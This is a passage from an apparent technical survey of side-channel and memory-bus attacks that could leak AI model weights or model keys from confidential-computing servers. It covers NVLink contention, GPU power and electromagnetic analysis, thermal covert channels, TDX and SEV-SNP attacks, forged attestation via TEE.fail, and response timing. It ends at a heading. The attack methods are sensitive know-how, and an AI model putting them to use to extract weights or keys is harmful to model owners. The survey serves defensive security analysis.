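Taking these measurements also requires access to the NVLink network. The observer could tap the wires, run programs on a connected GPU, or read traffic statistics from the switches. In Protected PCIe, the confidential VM controls the switches, so the host should not be able to read their statistics. In NVIDIA's other arrangements, the operator can control the switches. NVIDIA's guide to servers with NVSwitch describes a "service VM", a privileged virtual machine that runs the switch software. An operator with access to this VM might be able to see how much data passes through each link, depending on what the switches report in confidential mode.

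### Racks with shared switches

NVIDIA's largest systems extend NVLink beyond a single server. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, and by default any of them can communicate with any other. An administrator can divide the rack into partitions for different tenants, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*.

Partitions remove much of what the published attacks relied on. NVIDIA states in its switch manual that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them, so a tenant could not reserve memory on another tenant's GPU as in *Spy in the GPU-box*. NVIDIA also allocates each NVLink to a single tenant. The congestion that Zhang and colleagues measured came from two programs using the same link, so it should not occur between partitions.

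The tenants still share the switch chips. NVIDIA describes the network in its newest rack as "non-blocking", which normally means that the switches have enough capacity for every link to run at full speed at once. That should prevent large slowdowns, but it doesn't guarantee that one tenant's traffic has no effect on the timing of another's. Tenants may share parts inside a switch, such as buffers or the circuits that decide which data goes first. Shared parts of this kind caused the leaks between MIG partitions, so a similar search on the switches seems likely to find a leak, though it may be too weak for an attacker to use.

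A rack without partitions is riskier. NVIDIA advises administrators to confirm they need partitions before using them, since the software that schedules jobs and controls memory sharing often gives enough isolation. This may well be true when all the users trust the operator, but the owner of a confidential VM doesn't trust the operator, who controls that software. A provider would therefore need a way to verify NVIDIA's assurance that tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink.

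Attacks on confidential computing through NVLink mostly concern future systems, because the GB200 uses the Grace CPU, which NVIDIA doesn't currently support for confidential computing. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink network. It encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA advertises this protection for "shared or cloud environments", so different tenants may share NVLink switches.

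Encryption should prevent these tenants from reading each other's traffic, even if the operator sets up the partitions badly or dishonestly. It would not stop the operator from placing its own GPUs in the victim's partition and measuring contention. Attestation could help if the signed report showed which GPUs share a partition, because the provider could then withhold the model key. Protected PCIe already includes the switches' configuration in attestation, but NVIDIA's descriptions of the Rubin rack don't make clear whether the rack's attestation report covers partitions.

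As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of NVLink contention on Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin GPUs, with or without confidential mode. Timing results from the P100 and V100 show that NVLink can leak information, but they came from older links and from machines whose users could all access each other's GPUs. A test on a modern rack would need to measure whether heavy traffic in one partition changes transfer times in another. If it does, a further test could measure whether the signal is precise enough to count a model's layers.

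## Electromagnetic and power measurements

A model's weights affect how much current a GPU draws while it computes, though they have almost no effect on the timing or volume of traffic over PCIe and NVLink. Researchers have used the effect on current to recover thousands of weights from small NVIDIA devices, and have detected a much weaker version of the leak on a large consumer card running a language model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack of this kind that recovers weights from an H100 or a B200, with or without confidential mode. Encryption would do little to prevent such an attack, because the GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them.

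### Why a chip's emissions depend on its data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a tiny wire. Changing the bit moves a small electric charge and leaving it unchanged moves almost none, so the current that the chip draws depends partly on how many bits change in each clock cycle. A changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A recording of the current or the field over time is called a trace.

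An attacker may learn something from a single trace, because different kinds of computation leave different patterns in it. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded traces of the small open language model Llama 3.2 1B running on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5. Their trace for a single output token shows the model's 16 layers one after another, so an observer could count them. The count would reveal a detail of the architecture but no weights, because one multiplication contributes far too little to the trace to stand out from the chip's other activity.

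To recover weights, the attacker needs many traces of the same calculation with different inputs. The attacker guesses the value of a weight and checks whether the guess explains how the signal varied from one input to the next. This method, called correlation analysis, comes from research on smart cards, where the secret was an encryption key.

### One multiplication by a secret weight

A neural network layer mostly computes sums of products, in which each input is multiplied by a weight. The GPU can't add up a long sum in one step, so it keeps a running total in a register, a small storage slot inside the processor. At each step it replaces the old total with a new one:

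new total = old total + weight × input

Suppose the old total is 20 and the secret weight is 3. If the input is 5, the GPU adds 3 × 5 and replaces 20 with 35. In binary, 010100 becomes 100011, so five bits change. The attacker doesn't know the weight but knows the old total and the input, so they can work out how many bits would change for each possible weight.

| Input | Bits that change if the weight is 3 | If it is 4 | If it is 5 |
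|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Since the real weight is 3, the signal should be strongest for inputs 5 and 7. The attacker compares each column with the measurements by calculating a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no relationship. With no noise, the guesses 3, 4 and 5 would score 1.00, 0.32 and −0.12.

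Real measurements are very noisy because thousands of other bits change at the same moment. The right guess may score only slightly higher than the wrong ones, so the attacker needs more traces to tell them apart reliably. As a rule of thumb, halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of traces an attack needs.

Once the attacker has found the weight, they can calculate the new total and move on to the next weight. They can reuse the same traces, so each further weight mostly takes computing time. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but some hardware adds four products before it updates the register. The attacker must then guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of them to zero, which leaves only 256 values to guess.

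### Reading GPU activity from across a room

A GPU's overall activity is much easier to measure than individual weights. *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang et al., 2022) detected this activity from several metres away with an antenna and a software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer can tune to a wide range of frequencies. The tests covered six consumer graphics cards, three from NVIDIA and three from AMD.

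The signal came from the clock that times data transfers to and from the card's memory. To save energy, a graphics card switches this clock between a few fixed speeds as its workload changes. On the NVIDIA cards, for example, a signal near 810 megahertz appeared whenever the clock ran at that speed and disappeared when it switched to another. An observer could therefore tell roughly when the GPU was busy.

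When the computer's case had a translucent side panel, the antenna picked up every card from more than 3 metres away in almost every direction. It still detected some signals at 6 metres, the farthest the researchers' office allowed. An all-metal case weakened the signal in some directions without blocking it. A plaster wall reduced the signal's power by at most a quarter, and a thick concrete wall by up to 86%.

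Zhan and colleagues used the signal to identify which of 50 popular websites someone was opening. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. Within a metre, average accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 85.3%, depending on the card and operating system. On one NVIDIA card, the GTX 1650, accuracy was 93.2% at 6 metres.

Fixing the clock at one speed, an apparent defense, produced a second, more informative signal on the NVIDIA cards, whose strength varied with the amount of memory traffic. On an RTX 3060, the attack's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 89.1%.

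The second signal is probably more relevant to an AI server, because a busy data-centre GPU has little reason to switch its memory clock, but its memory traffic rises and falls as it processes prompts and generates tokens. Zhan and colleagues did not test an AI model or a GPU with high-bandwidth memory in its package. Among confidential GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000 is the closest match to the cards they tested, because its memory is also in separate chips. Encrypting the data sent to those chips would not hide the amount. An antenna might therefore reveal when the server was busy and perhaps some details of the model's architecture, but this signal would not reveal its weights.

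### Recovering weights from Jetson devices

Until 2023, physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only the architecture of neural networks. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used correlation analysis to recover weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones.

The researchers removed each board's heat sink and cooled it with a fan. They got good signals by placing a probe between capacitors that help smooth the chip's power supply. On the older Jetson Nano they could also measure at the chip's surface, but the capacitors were easier to use. They needed at least 5 billion samples per second to see the leak, and their oscilloscope took 10 billion.

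The attacker also needs to know the model's architecture and the inputs for each trace. Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to a second, identical device and could freely change the weights on it. They used this device to find when each weight affected the signal, by comparing traces in which the weight stayed the same with traces in which it varied.

The main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters (weights and constants called biases). The parameters had random values instead of trained ones.

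| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Streaming multiprocessors (SMs) | 1 | 8 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

Even the larger result is well under 1% of the network. On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after the first layer because later layers add four products at a time. Horvath and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to recover a whole model from either board, but they thought a well-funded company or state might have enough.

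NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. This is reasonable advice for someone who owns both the device and the model, but it doesn't help a provider whose model runs in a customer's building.

### Tensor Cores and a language model

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large AI models mostly run on Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. A Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, and each product carries information about that weight, although so much parallel work might be expected to hide its signal.

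The researchers therefore predicted the combined number of bit changes across 16 results instead of just one. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, typically using 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight. For one weight, combining the signals from three moments reduced this to about 10,000. They still had to choose inputs so that only one weight in each group of four affected the result.

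They also tested a much larger GPU, a consumer RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B. This time they left the card's cooling in place and used an antenna, first 25 centimetres from the chip and then a metre away with glass in between. The traces clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. When the researchers changed a single weight, a statistical test detected a difference in the signal.

The attempt to recover weights from a metre away was less successful. Each attack used 2 million traces to rank 5,106 possible values for a weight. In three published examples, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. An attacker would not know which ranking to trust, but the results are far better than chance.

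The GPU added eight products at a time, and the researchers also made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. Without that knowledge, their method could require about 18 trillion combinations for each weight. It would also require holding the other inputs constant, which is difficult in a language model because the attacker can choose words but not the numbers that represent them. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say it isn't yet practical.

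The Raspberry Pi study recovered text instead of weights. Alhalawani and colleagues identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words the model had just generated. In a second attack, they estimated the model's internal values and used its published weights to turn them into words. That attack also recovered the general meaning of users' prompts. In this form, the second attack requires the weights, so it threatens the users of open models more than the owner of a secret one.

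### From a Jetson to an H100 or B200

None of these weight-recovery experiments used a data-centre GPU. They do provide some evidence about the obstacles an attacker would face on one.

| Obstacle | What researchers measured | What is still only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel units | Full recovery of a small layer on 8 SMs, and a weak weight signal from an RTX 4090 | Several probes could cover a data-centre GPU |
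| Batching | A modest increase in traces on the Orin Nano | The effect of mixing different users' prompts |
| Heat sinks | Recovery with the heat sink off, and a weak signal with it on | Whether an attacker could uncover an H100 and keep it running |
| Packaging | Different probe positions on the two Jetson boards | Where, or whether, an H100 or B200 leaks usable signals |
| Model size | At most 9,564 parameters recovered | The cost of recovering billions |

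Having many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) offers only limited protection. An H100 has up to 132 SMs, but an RTX 4090 has 128 and still gave off a signal that depended on its weights. On the Orin Nano, every active SM leaked some weights, though not necessarily all of them. *BarraCUDA* suggests placing several probes over a large GPU to record its SMs in parallel, but this would cost more and nobody in these studies tried it.

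Batching, or processing several requests together, also has a mixed effect. On the Orin Nano, increasing the batch from 1 image to 16 raised the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. The RTX 4090 tests used batches of 32 and 128, but every request in a batch was identical, which probably strengthened the signal. A commercial server would normally combine different prompts, and an attacker who didn't know all of them would face more noise. But on a customer's premises, the operator may be able to exclude other users and fill every batch with the same prompt.

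Cooling could be a greater practical problem. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so anyone who removed its heat sink would have to cool it another way or it would shut down within seconds. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues avoided near-field measurements on the RTX 4090 partly because removing its heat sink could damage the card. An attacker might instead measure the power-supply components around an H100, as *BarraCUDA* did on the Jetson boards, but those components would carry the combined current of far more circuits.

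The two Jetson boards show that packaging makes it hard to predict where a probe will pick up a GPU's signal. With the first probe, the researchers found no GPU signal on the surface of the Orin Nano's chip, but they did find one at nearby capacitors. A higher-frequency probe later picked up a signal above the chip too. An H100 has memory stacks beside the processor, and a B200 has two processor dies in one package. Both have much more complicated power supplies than a Jetson, so an attacker would have to search for a usable position from scratch.

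Model size is the most convincing obstacle. At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of five minutes per weight, recovering the 397 billion parameters of the Qwen model that NVIDIA used in its benchmark would take about 3.8 million years. The work is easy to divide, but even 100,000 computers would need 38 years. Faster software could reduce this considerably, but the estimate leaves out the harder cases in which an attacker must guess several weights together.

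Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of additional weights. *Kraken* points out that an attacker would only need to recover those. By the same calculation, recovering 10 million of them would take about a year on 100 computers. This assumes that the attack works equally well on every layer of a model running on a data-centre GPU, which nobody has shown.

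A language model trained from scratch has another protection that the image networks lacked. An image goes directly into the first layer, so the attacker knows the numbers that the GPU multiplies by the weights. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using a table that is part of the weights. If that table is secret, the attacker doesn't know the inputs to the first multiplication. The *Kraken* experiment avoided this problem because Llama's weights are public.

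The published methods therefore seem unlikely to let an attacker copy a large proprietary model from an H100. Recovering a small, carefully chosen set of weights is more plausible, and recovering the number of layers would probably be easier still. An attacker who can open the machine might also do better to place an interposer on the CPU's memory.

### Power, frequency and temperature readings without a probe

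GPUs contain their own power and temperature sensors, so an attacker may not need any measuring equipment. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these sensors to study language and image models on an A40, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from the Ampere generation. They read power and temperature about seven times per second with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which doesn't require administrator rights.

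Larger models used more power and heated the GPU faster. The researchers recorded each model for two minutes at a time and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier identified the number of attention heads (parallel parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) with 100% accuracy among nine models the researchers had built. For the models with 16 heads, it then identified the number of layers with 96.25% accuracy. It also recognised the model's family among eight published language models, with an average accuracy of 89%.

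This is closer to fingerprinting than to reconstructing an unknown architecture, because two different designs could easily use similar amounts of power. Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the GPU cool to 28°C between recordings, although they argue this would be unnecessary with a continuous workload.

Seven readings per second are too few to reveal individual weights. *BarraCUDA* needed at least 5 billion samples per second. A GPU running at 1.5 gigahertz completes more than 200 million clock cycles between readings, so the contribution of any one multiplication is too small to detect in the average.

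The attack assumes that the attacker is another tenant on the same GPU and can observe the victim because the sensors measure the whole chip. With pass-through, no other tenant shares the GPU. The driver also moves into the confidential VM, so the host can't simply run nvidia-smi on the GPU. The host may still get similar information from three sources.

NVIDIA doesn't list which health readings remain available through the management controller. The company told Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry (sensor readings of this kind) should be disabled for confidential computing. That sounds like a recommendation to operators, which would not protect a provider from a dishonest operator. A provider could find out more by comparing the controller's readings with confidential mode on and off.

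The GPU's control registers are another possible source, since the host can still read undocumented fields, some of which might show temperature, power or clock speed. Clock speed can also reveal something about the workload. In the *Kraken* experiments, the RTX 4090's clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz when the batch size increased from 32 to 128.

Finally, the operator can measure the electricity going into the server or the heat coming out of it, and NVIDIA can't disable the operator's meter. A power meter would measure the combined use of the CPUs, fans and all the GPUs, and the server's power supply smooths out fast changes, but the reading would still show when the machine was busy. If eight GPUs were working on the same model, their power use would probably rise and fall together, making the pattern easier to see and perhaps clear enough for fingerprinting.

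Slow sensors are more dangerous if someone has planted a program inside the confidential VM. *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel* (González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga et al., 2023) describes a program that heats the GPU to send a 1 and lets it cool to send a 0. A second program reads the temperature sensor. The channel carried 1.38 bits per second on a desktop RTX 2070 and 8.75 on a small Jetson TX2.

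At 1.38 bits per second, sending 397 gigabytes of weights would take more than 70,000 years. But the customer already has the encrypted model, so if the program could read the decryption key, it would only need to send that. A 256-bit key would take about three minutes. An H100 might heat and cool more slowly than the cards in these tests, and other work on the GPU would cause errors, but even at one bit per minute, sending the key would take just over four hours.

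## Attacks on the CPU side of the confidential machine

An attacker may be able to steal a model's weights without measuring the GPU, because the model key and the decrypted weights both pass through the confidential VM, which runs on the CPU along with the driver that controls the GPU. Since 2024, researchers have extracted several kinds of cryptographic key from confidential VMs on Intel and AMD processors, mostly with software that a dishonest host could run. The main studies (TDXdown, CounterSEVeillance, TDXploit, TELESCOPE and TEE.fail) don't report extracting a model's weights or a model-decryption key, but an operator could probably use TEE.fail's method to obtain a model key.

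### The model key as a target

In 2026, researchers read a confidential VM's memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that speed, reading a 256-bit model key would take about five seconds, and reading the 397 gigabytes of Qwen weights would take about 1,900 years. As with the thermal covert channel, the operator would need only the key to recover the weights, because they already have the encrypted copy.

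Several other secrets on the CPU side are about as small and could also lead to the weights.

| Secret | Where it is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The confidential VM's memory | Decrypt the copy of the weights on disk |
| GPU session keys | The confidential VM's memory | Decrypt the weights as they pass through the bounce buffer |
| The VM's private key for its connection to the key service | The confidential VM's memory | Possibly impersonate the VM and receive the model key |
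| The CPU's attestation key | A protected part of the CPU platform | Pass off an ordinary computer as a confidential VM and receive the model key |

The model key might be in memory only briefly, since the software can erase it after loading the weights. This protects the key less on a customer's premises, where the operator can restart the VM and repeat the attack. But the provider would see a new key request after each restart and could limit how many it grants.

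### Single-stepping on Intel TDX

Intel's technology for confidential VMs is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both prevent the host from reading a VM's memory, but the host still decides when the VM runs, on which core and at what speed. In a technique called single-stepping, the host can set a timer to interrupt the VM so soon after it starts that the VM completes only one instruction.

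The host can also block the VM's access to a page, a small block of memory. When the VM tries to use that page, the host learns roughly which part of a program is about to run. An attacker can therefore let the VM run normally and start stepping only when it reaches interesting code.

Single-stepping can reveal a secret through the number of steps, even though it doesn't show the attacker any data. If a program runs a loop one extra time whenever part of a key has a certain value, an attacker who counts the instructions can tell whether it has that value. Cryptographers try to avoid this by writing constant-time code, which follows the same path and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is.

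Intel's TDX module, a trusted layer of software between the host and the VM, includes a defense against single-stepping. After each interruption, the module checks how far the VM has advanced and how much time has passed. If the pattern looks suspicious, the module lets the VM run a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before it returns control to the host.

*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) presented two ways around this defense. The module measured time with a fixed-rate clock, but the host can slow down the core that runs the VM until a single instruction takes long enough to look normal. In tests covering 1.26 million instructions, no step ran more than one instruction, and the researchers could detect the 0.8% of attempts that ran none.

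A second attack, StumbleStepping, uses the defense itself as a side channel. The module runs a random number of the VM's instructions one at a time and accesses the same record in memory each time it enters the VM. An attacker on another core can detect those accesses through the cache and count the instructions.

Wilke and colleagues used both attacks to steal private keys for ECDSA, a common method of signing data. Each ECDSA signature uses a new random number, and anyone who learns the first few bits of enough of these numbers can calculate the private key. In OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used encryption libraries, the length of one loop sometimes revealed those bits.

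With single-stepping, the researchers recorded 170,000 OpenSSL signatures in 94 minutes. Only 33 of them leaked useful information, but those were enough to recover the key. With StumbleStepping, they needed 700,000 wolfSSL signatures, which took 56 minutes. Both experiments used less common variants of ECDSA, and the victim was a program the researchers had written to sign repeatedly. The program also gave the attack software the library's location in memory, which a real attacker would have to find.

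In its reply to *TDXDown* (2024), Intel rated the severity of the single-stepping flaw 2.5 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. It attributed the stolen keys to flaws in the libraries. Intel treated StumbleStepping as outside the scope of the defense and left it to programmers to write code whose instruction count doesn't depend on a secret.

The fix lasted less than a year. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) worked out the new defense's internal state from a VM they controlled. This let them predict its behavior and single-step the victim with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than they could achieve with no defense.

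Intel (2025) released a further fix that August, in module versions 1.5.16 and 2.0.8 for different processor generations. In its advisory, Intel doesn't name TDXploit but thanks the paper's five authors for reporting a predictable seed in the module's random-number generator. It again rated the severity low. Attestation covers firmware, so a provider can refuse to send the model key to a machine running an older version.

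TDXploit takes one step every 3.7 milliseconds, which is too slow to follow the weights themselves. Even if the VM needed only one instruction to decrypt each 16 bytes of the 397-gigabyte model, stepping through the decryption would take almost three years, and the steps wouldn't show the decrypted values.

Another attack in the same study is more relevant to a model key. Rauscher and colleagues could tell whether the VM had recently used a chosen piece of memory by timing how long the CPU took to remove it from the cache. They recovered a full key for AES, a standard cipher, from measurements of 8,986 encryptions. If a provider encrypted its model with AES, about the first 150 kilobytes of the weights would contain more than that many blocks.

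The amount of data would therefore not protect the key, but different encryption software probably would. The attack worked on an AES program that looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. Server CPUs have AES instructions that don't need these tables, so a provider can avoid this leak by making sure all its encryption software uses them.

### Performance counters on AMD and Intel

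NVIDIA disables a GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, but this does not affect the CPU's counters. On AMD processors, the host can read many of them while a confidential VM is running. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) examined 335 types of event and found that 228 were visible to the host.

The attacker single-steps the program and reads the counters before and after each instruction to learn what kind of instruction it was. One counter, for example, shows whether the program jumped to another part of its code. The attacker compares these readings with a copy of the program to find out which path the program took, and works out the secret from that path.

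This gave Gast and colleagues much more information per signature than TDXdown had obtained from instruction counts alone. They recovered a 4,096-bit private key for RSA, another signature method, from a single signature in less than eight minutes, and succeeded with all ten keys they tried. They also reduced the guesses needed for a six-digit login code to an average of 31.1.

In another experiment, they recovered the long-term secret from which a program generates those login codes. The secret leaked through an ordinary routine that converts it from text into binary. A model key could leak in a similar way if the key service sent it as text and the VM decoded it with an unprotected routine. A constant-time cipher would not help, because the key would leak before the cipher used it. Gast and colleagues think it is impractical to harden everything in a VM against such leaks, since it contains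 an operating system and many other programs.

AMD had excluded counters from its guarantees, reasoning that a VM's data is usually confidential but its code isn't. The attack showed that counters can reveal data too. AMD's reasoning also applies poorly to AI providers, because the code that runs a model may reveal the model's architecture. AMD confirmed the findings in May 2024 and planned to add further protection with a feature that virtualizes the counters.

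*TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes making the counters slightly inaccurate, by no more than 1,024 events. Switching them off would be simpler, but cloud companies need them to monitor performance and detect malicious programs, according to TU Graz, the Austrian university where most of the team works. In the paper's tests, known attacks that had taken 0.58 to 429 seconds took 1 to 775.6 days. The estimated loss of speed was less than 0.09%. Whether the counters are inaccurate or switched off, a provider on someone else's premises would need a defense that the host can't turn off.

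On Intel processors, two logical cores can share the hardware of one physical core. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) used a performance counter on one logical core to spy on a confidential VM on the other. The counter includes speculative work, which the CPU starts early to save time by guessing which path a program will take. If the guess is wrong, the CPU discards the results, but the counter still includes the work.

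An attacker can exploit this when the VM contains certain code that compares values. By making the processor guess wrong, the attacker can make the comparison use secret data, and the counter then reveals something about the result. Rauscher and colleagues used this to read the VM's memory at the 52.6 bits per second mentioned above. They also located the VM's operating system in memory in less than two seconds, although systems randomize its location to make attacks harder.

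Of the software attacks here, TELESCOPE is the most direct threat to a model key, because the attacker reads memory and doesn't have to wait for a calculation that leaks the key. The attacker would still have to find the key among many gigabytes of other data. Details of the model's architecture are at similar risk. A two-kilobyte configuration file, which could list the number and sizes of the layers, would take about five minutes to read. As of December 2026, Intel doesn't appear to have published a reply to the study.

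### Attacks on AI models running on the CPU

Most of these studies attacked encryption software, but a few attacked AI models. In *TDXRay* (2026), researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google traced which small pieces of memory a TDX VM used. They recovered an AES key and users' prompts to a language model, but not the model's weights.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that programmers prevent such attacks by following its guidance for software inside the VM. That may be realistic for an encryption library but less so for a program that serves a language model, which makes many lookups that depend on the user's text. In its own statement on *TDXRay*, AMD describes the techniques as known, documented and outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

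Other researchers have attacked neural networks running inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects individual programs in areas called enclaves. *DNN Latency Sequencing* uses single-stepping to recover the networks' architecture. Another attack recovered the weights of a network's first layer with an average error of less than 1%.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) targets the weights of neural networks in AMD's confidential VMs. The attack uses a ciphertext side channel, meaning that it extracts information from patterns in encrypted memory. Its goal is a set of weights that makes a copy behave like the original network, even if the weights themselves differ.

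All three attacks need the CPU to run the neural network. On a machine with a confidential GPU, the CPU mostly handles text, loads the weights and sends commands, while the GPU does nearly all the calculations that these attacks observe. So the attacks, as published, would not work on a model running on an H100 or a B200.

### How encrypted memory leaks

The CPU encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. On current Intel and AMD servers, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. The encryption on the link to the GPU doesn't have this weakness.

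An observer who can see the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a value reappears. If the observer knows some of the values, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the values and not from the program's execution path or the addresses it uses.

The dictionary works only when a secret has few possible values. The CPU encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and a block containing 16 one-byte weights could have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, too many to list. A ciphertext side channel is therefore a poor way to read weights directly from memory, but it can work very well on the intermediate steps of a cryptographic calculation.

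Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption also changed with every write. Intel gave this up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

AMD's newer Zen 5 processors hide a VM's ciphertext from software on the host, but someone who opens the machine can still read it from the memory bus, the wires between the CPU and its memory modules.

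### TEE.fail and the memory bus

The memory modules in a server sit in slots, so an attacker can insert an interposer between a module and the motherboard. Two attacks published in autumn 2025 did this on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the interposers used in these attacks cost between $50 and $1,000.

In the WireTap attack, researchers only recorded encrypted memory traffic. They built a dictionary and used it to extract the key with which SGX signs attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that this takes less than 45 minutes. The Battering RAM attack interferes with the memory itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attack's interposer maps several addresses to the same physical location, which the attacker uses to extract secrets.

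Chuang and colleagues extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and disclosed the attack as TEE.fail in October 2025. They built their setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas an earlier study had needed equipment worth about $170,000. The setup could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers used their control of the host to place the data they wanted on that channel.

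TEE.fail is a physical attack, because the attacker has to insert a device into the machine, but the attacker learns information through a ciphertext side channel. It targets the CPU's encrypted memory and doesn't measure the GPU's circuits.

On an Intel server with all of Intel's security updates, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel uses this key to vouch for the other attestation keys on a machine, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. The signing process looks up values in a small table, at positions determined by a secret number. The researchers matched ciphertexts against the table to see which values the signing process used, and they recovered the key from a single signature.

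An attacker with the PCK could certify their own attestation keys and sign any TDX report. An ordinary computer could then pass as a confidential VM running approved software.

On a Zen 5 server, they took ECDSA signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM, even though the program used OpenSSL's constant-time code and AMD's ciphertext hiding was available on the processor. They did not extract an AMD attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) did obtain the secret from which AMD derives a processor's attestation key, on the older EPYC Milan generation. That attack exploited flaws in AMD's security processor using only software, so it was neither a physical attack nor a side channel.

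### What TEE.fail did to NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a confidential GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU or forging its signature. They tested this with dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications in TDX. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

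The attack worked because the GPU's report proves only that a real confidential GPU exists somewhere. The remote party relies on the CPU's report to show that the GPU belongs to the VM making the request, as on the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested. If an attacker can forge the TDX report, the remote party can't trust that connection. A fresh random number wouldn't prevent the attack, since the attacker could forward it to the real GPU and return the answer.

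For a model provider, this probably means the key service would send the model key to a computer whose memory the operator can read. The operator could then decrypt the weights on disk without breaking the confidential GPU. Chuang and colleagues did not try this with a model key, and a key service could make the attack harder by accepting only particular CPUs and GPUs.

The researchers did steal a similar kind of secret from Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs programs on private data. The network's computers all share one master key, which they keep in SGX enclaves. The researchers used the interposer to extract one computer's private key from its enclave, and used it to obtain the master key. They did this without attacking Intel's attestation keys, so better protection for those keys would not have stopped them.

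In its statement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that such physical attacks remain out of scope and lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and doesn't plan a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update. *TEE Anchor* describes it as unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for new hardware that solves the problem.

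Some services have responded by checking where a machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that ordinary attestation identifies the CPU model and the software but not the location, so a server in somebody's basement can pass. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying attestation to a known data centre. This would help a provider that trusts the data centre's owner. But if the provider ships its model to a customer, the approved location may be the customer's own building, where the customer could install the interposer.

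## What response timing tells an outside user

Someone with no access to the machine can still measure how long a model takes to answer. Researchers have used response times to learn about other people's prompts and to estimate a few details of a model's architecture. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have recovered a model's weights this way.

Confidential mode does little to stop a user from measuring response times, because it protects data inside the machine and the answers have to leave it. The GPU still does more work for a long prompt than for a short one. *When Agents Handle Secrets* puts the delay added by the mode at 4% to 8% for the H100, but this has little effect on a comparison of two response times if both are slightly longer.

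Encryption leaves the size of an answer visible, just as it does for transfers to the GPU. *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), explains that this is true of TLS, the standard that normally protects connections to online services. Chat services usually send each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider, can therefore record the size of each packet and the time between packets.

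An ordinary user can time only the answers to their own prompts. When the machine is on a customer's premises, its operator may both use the model and control the network, and can also time traffic inside the machine.

### Shared prompt caches

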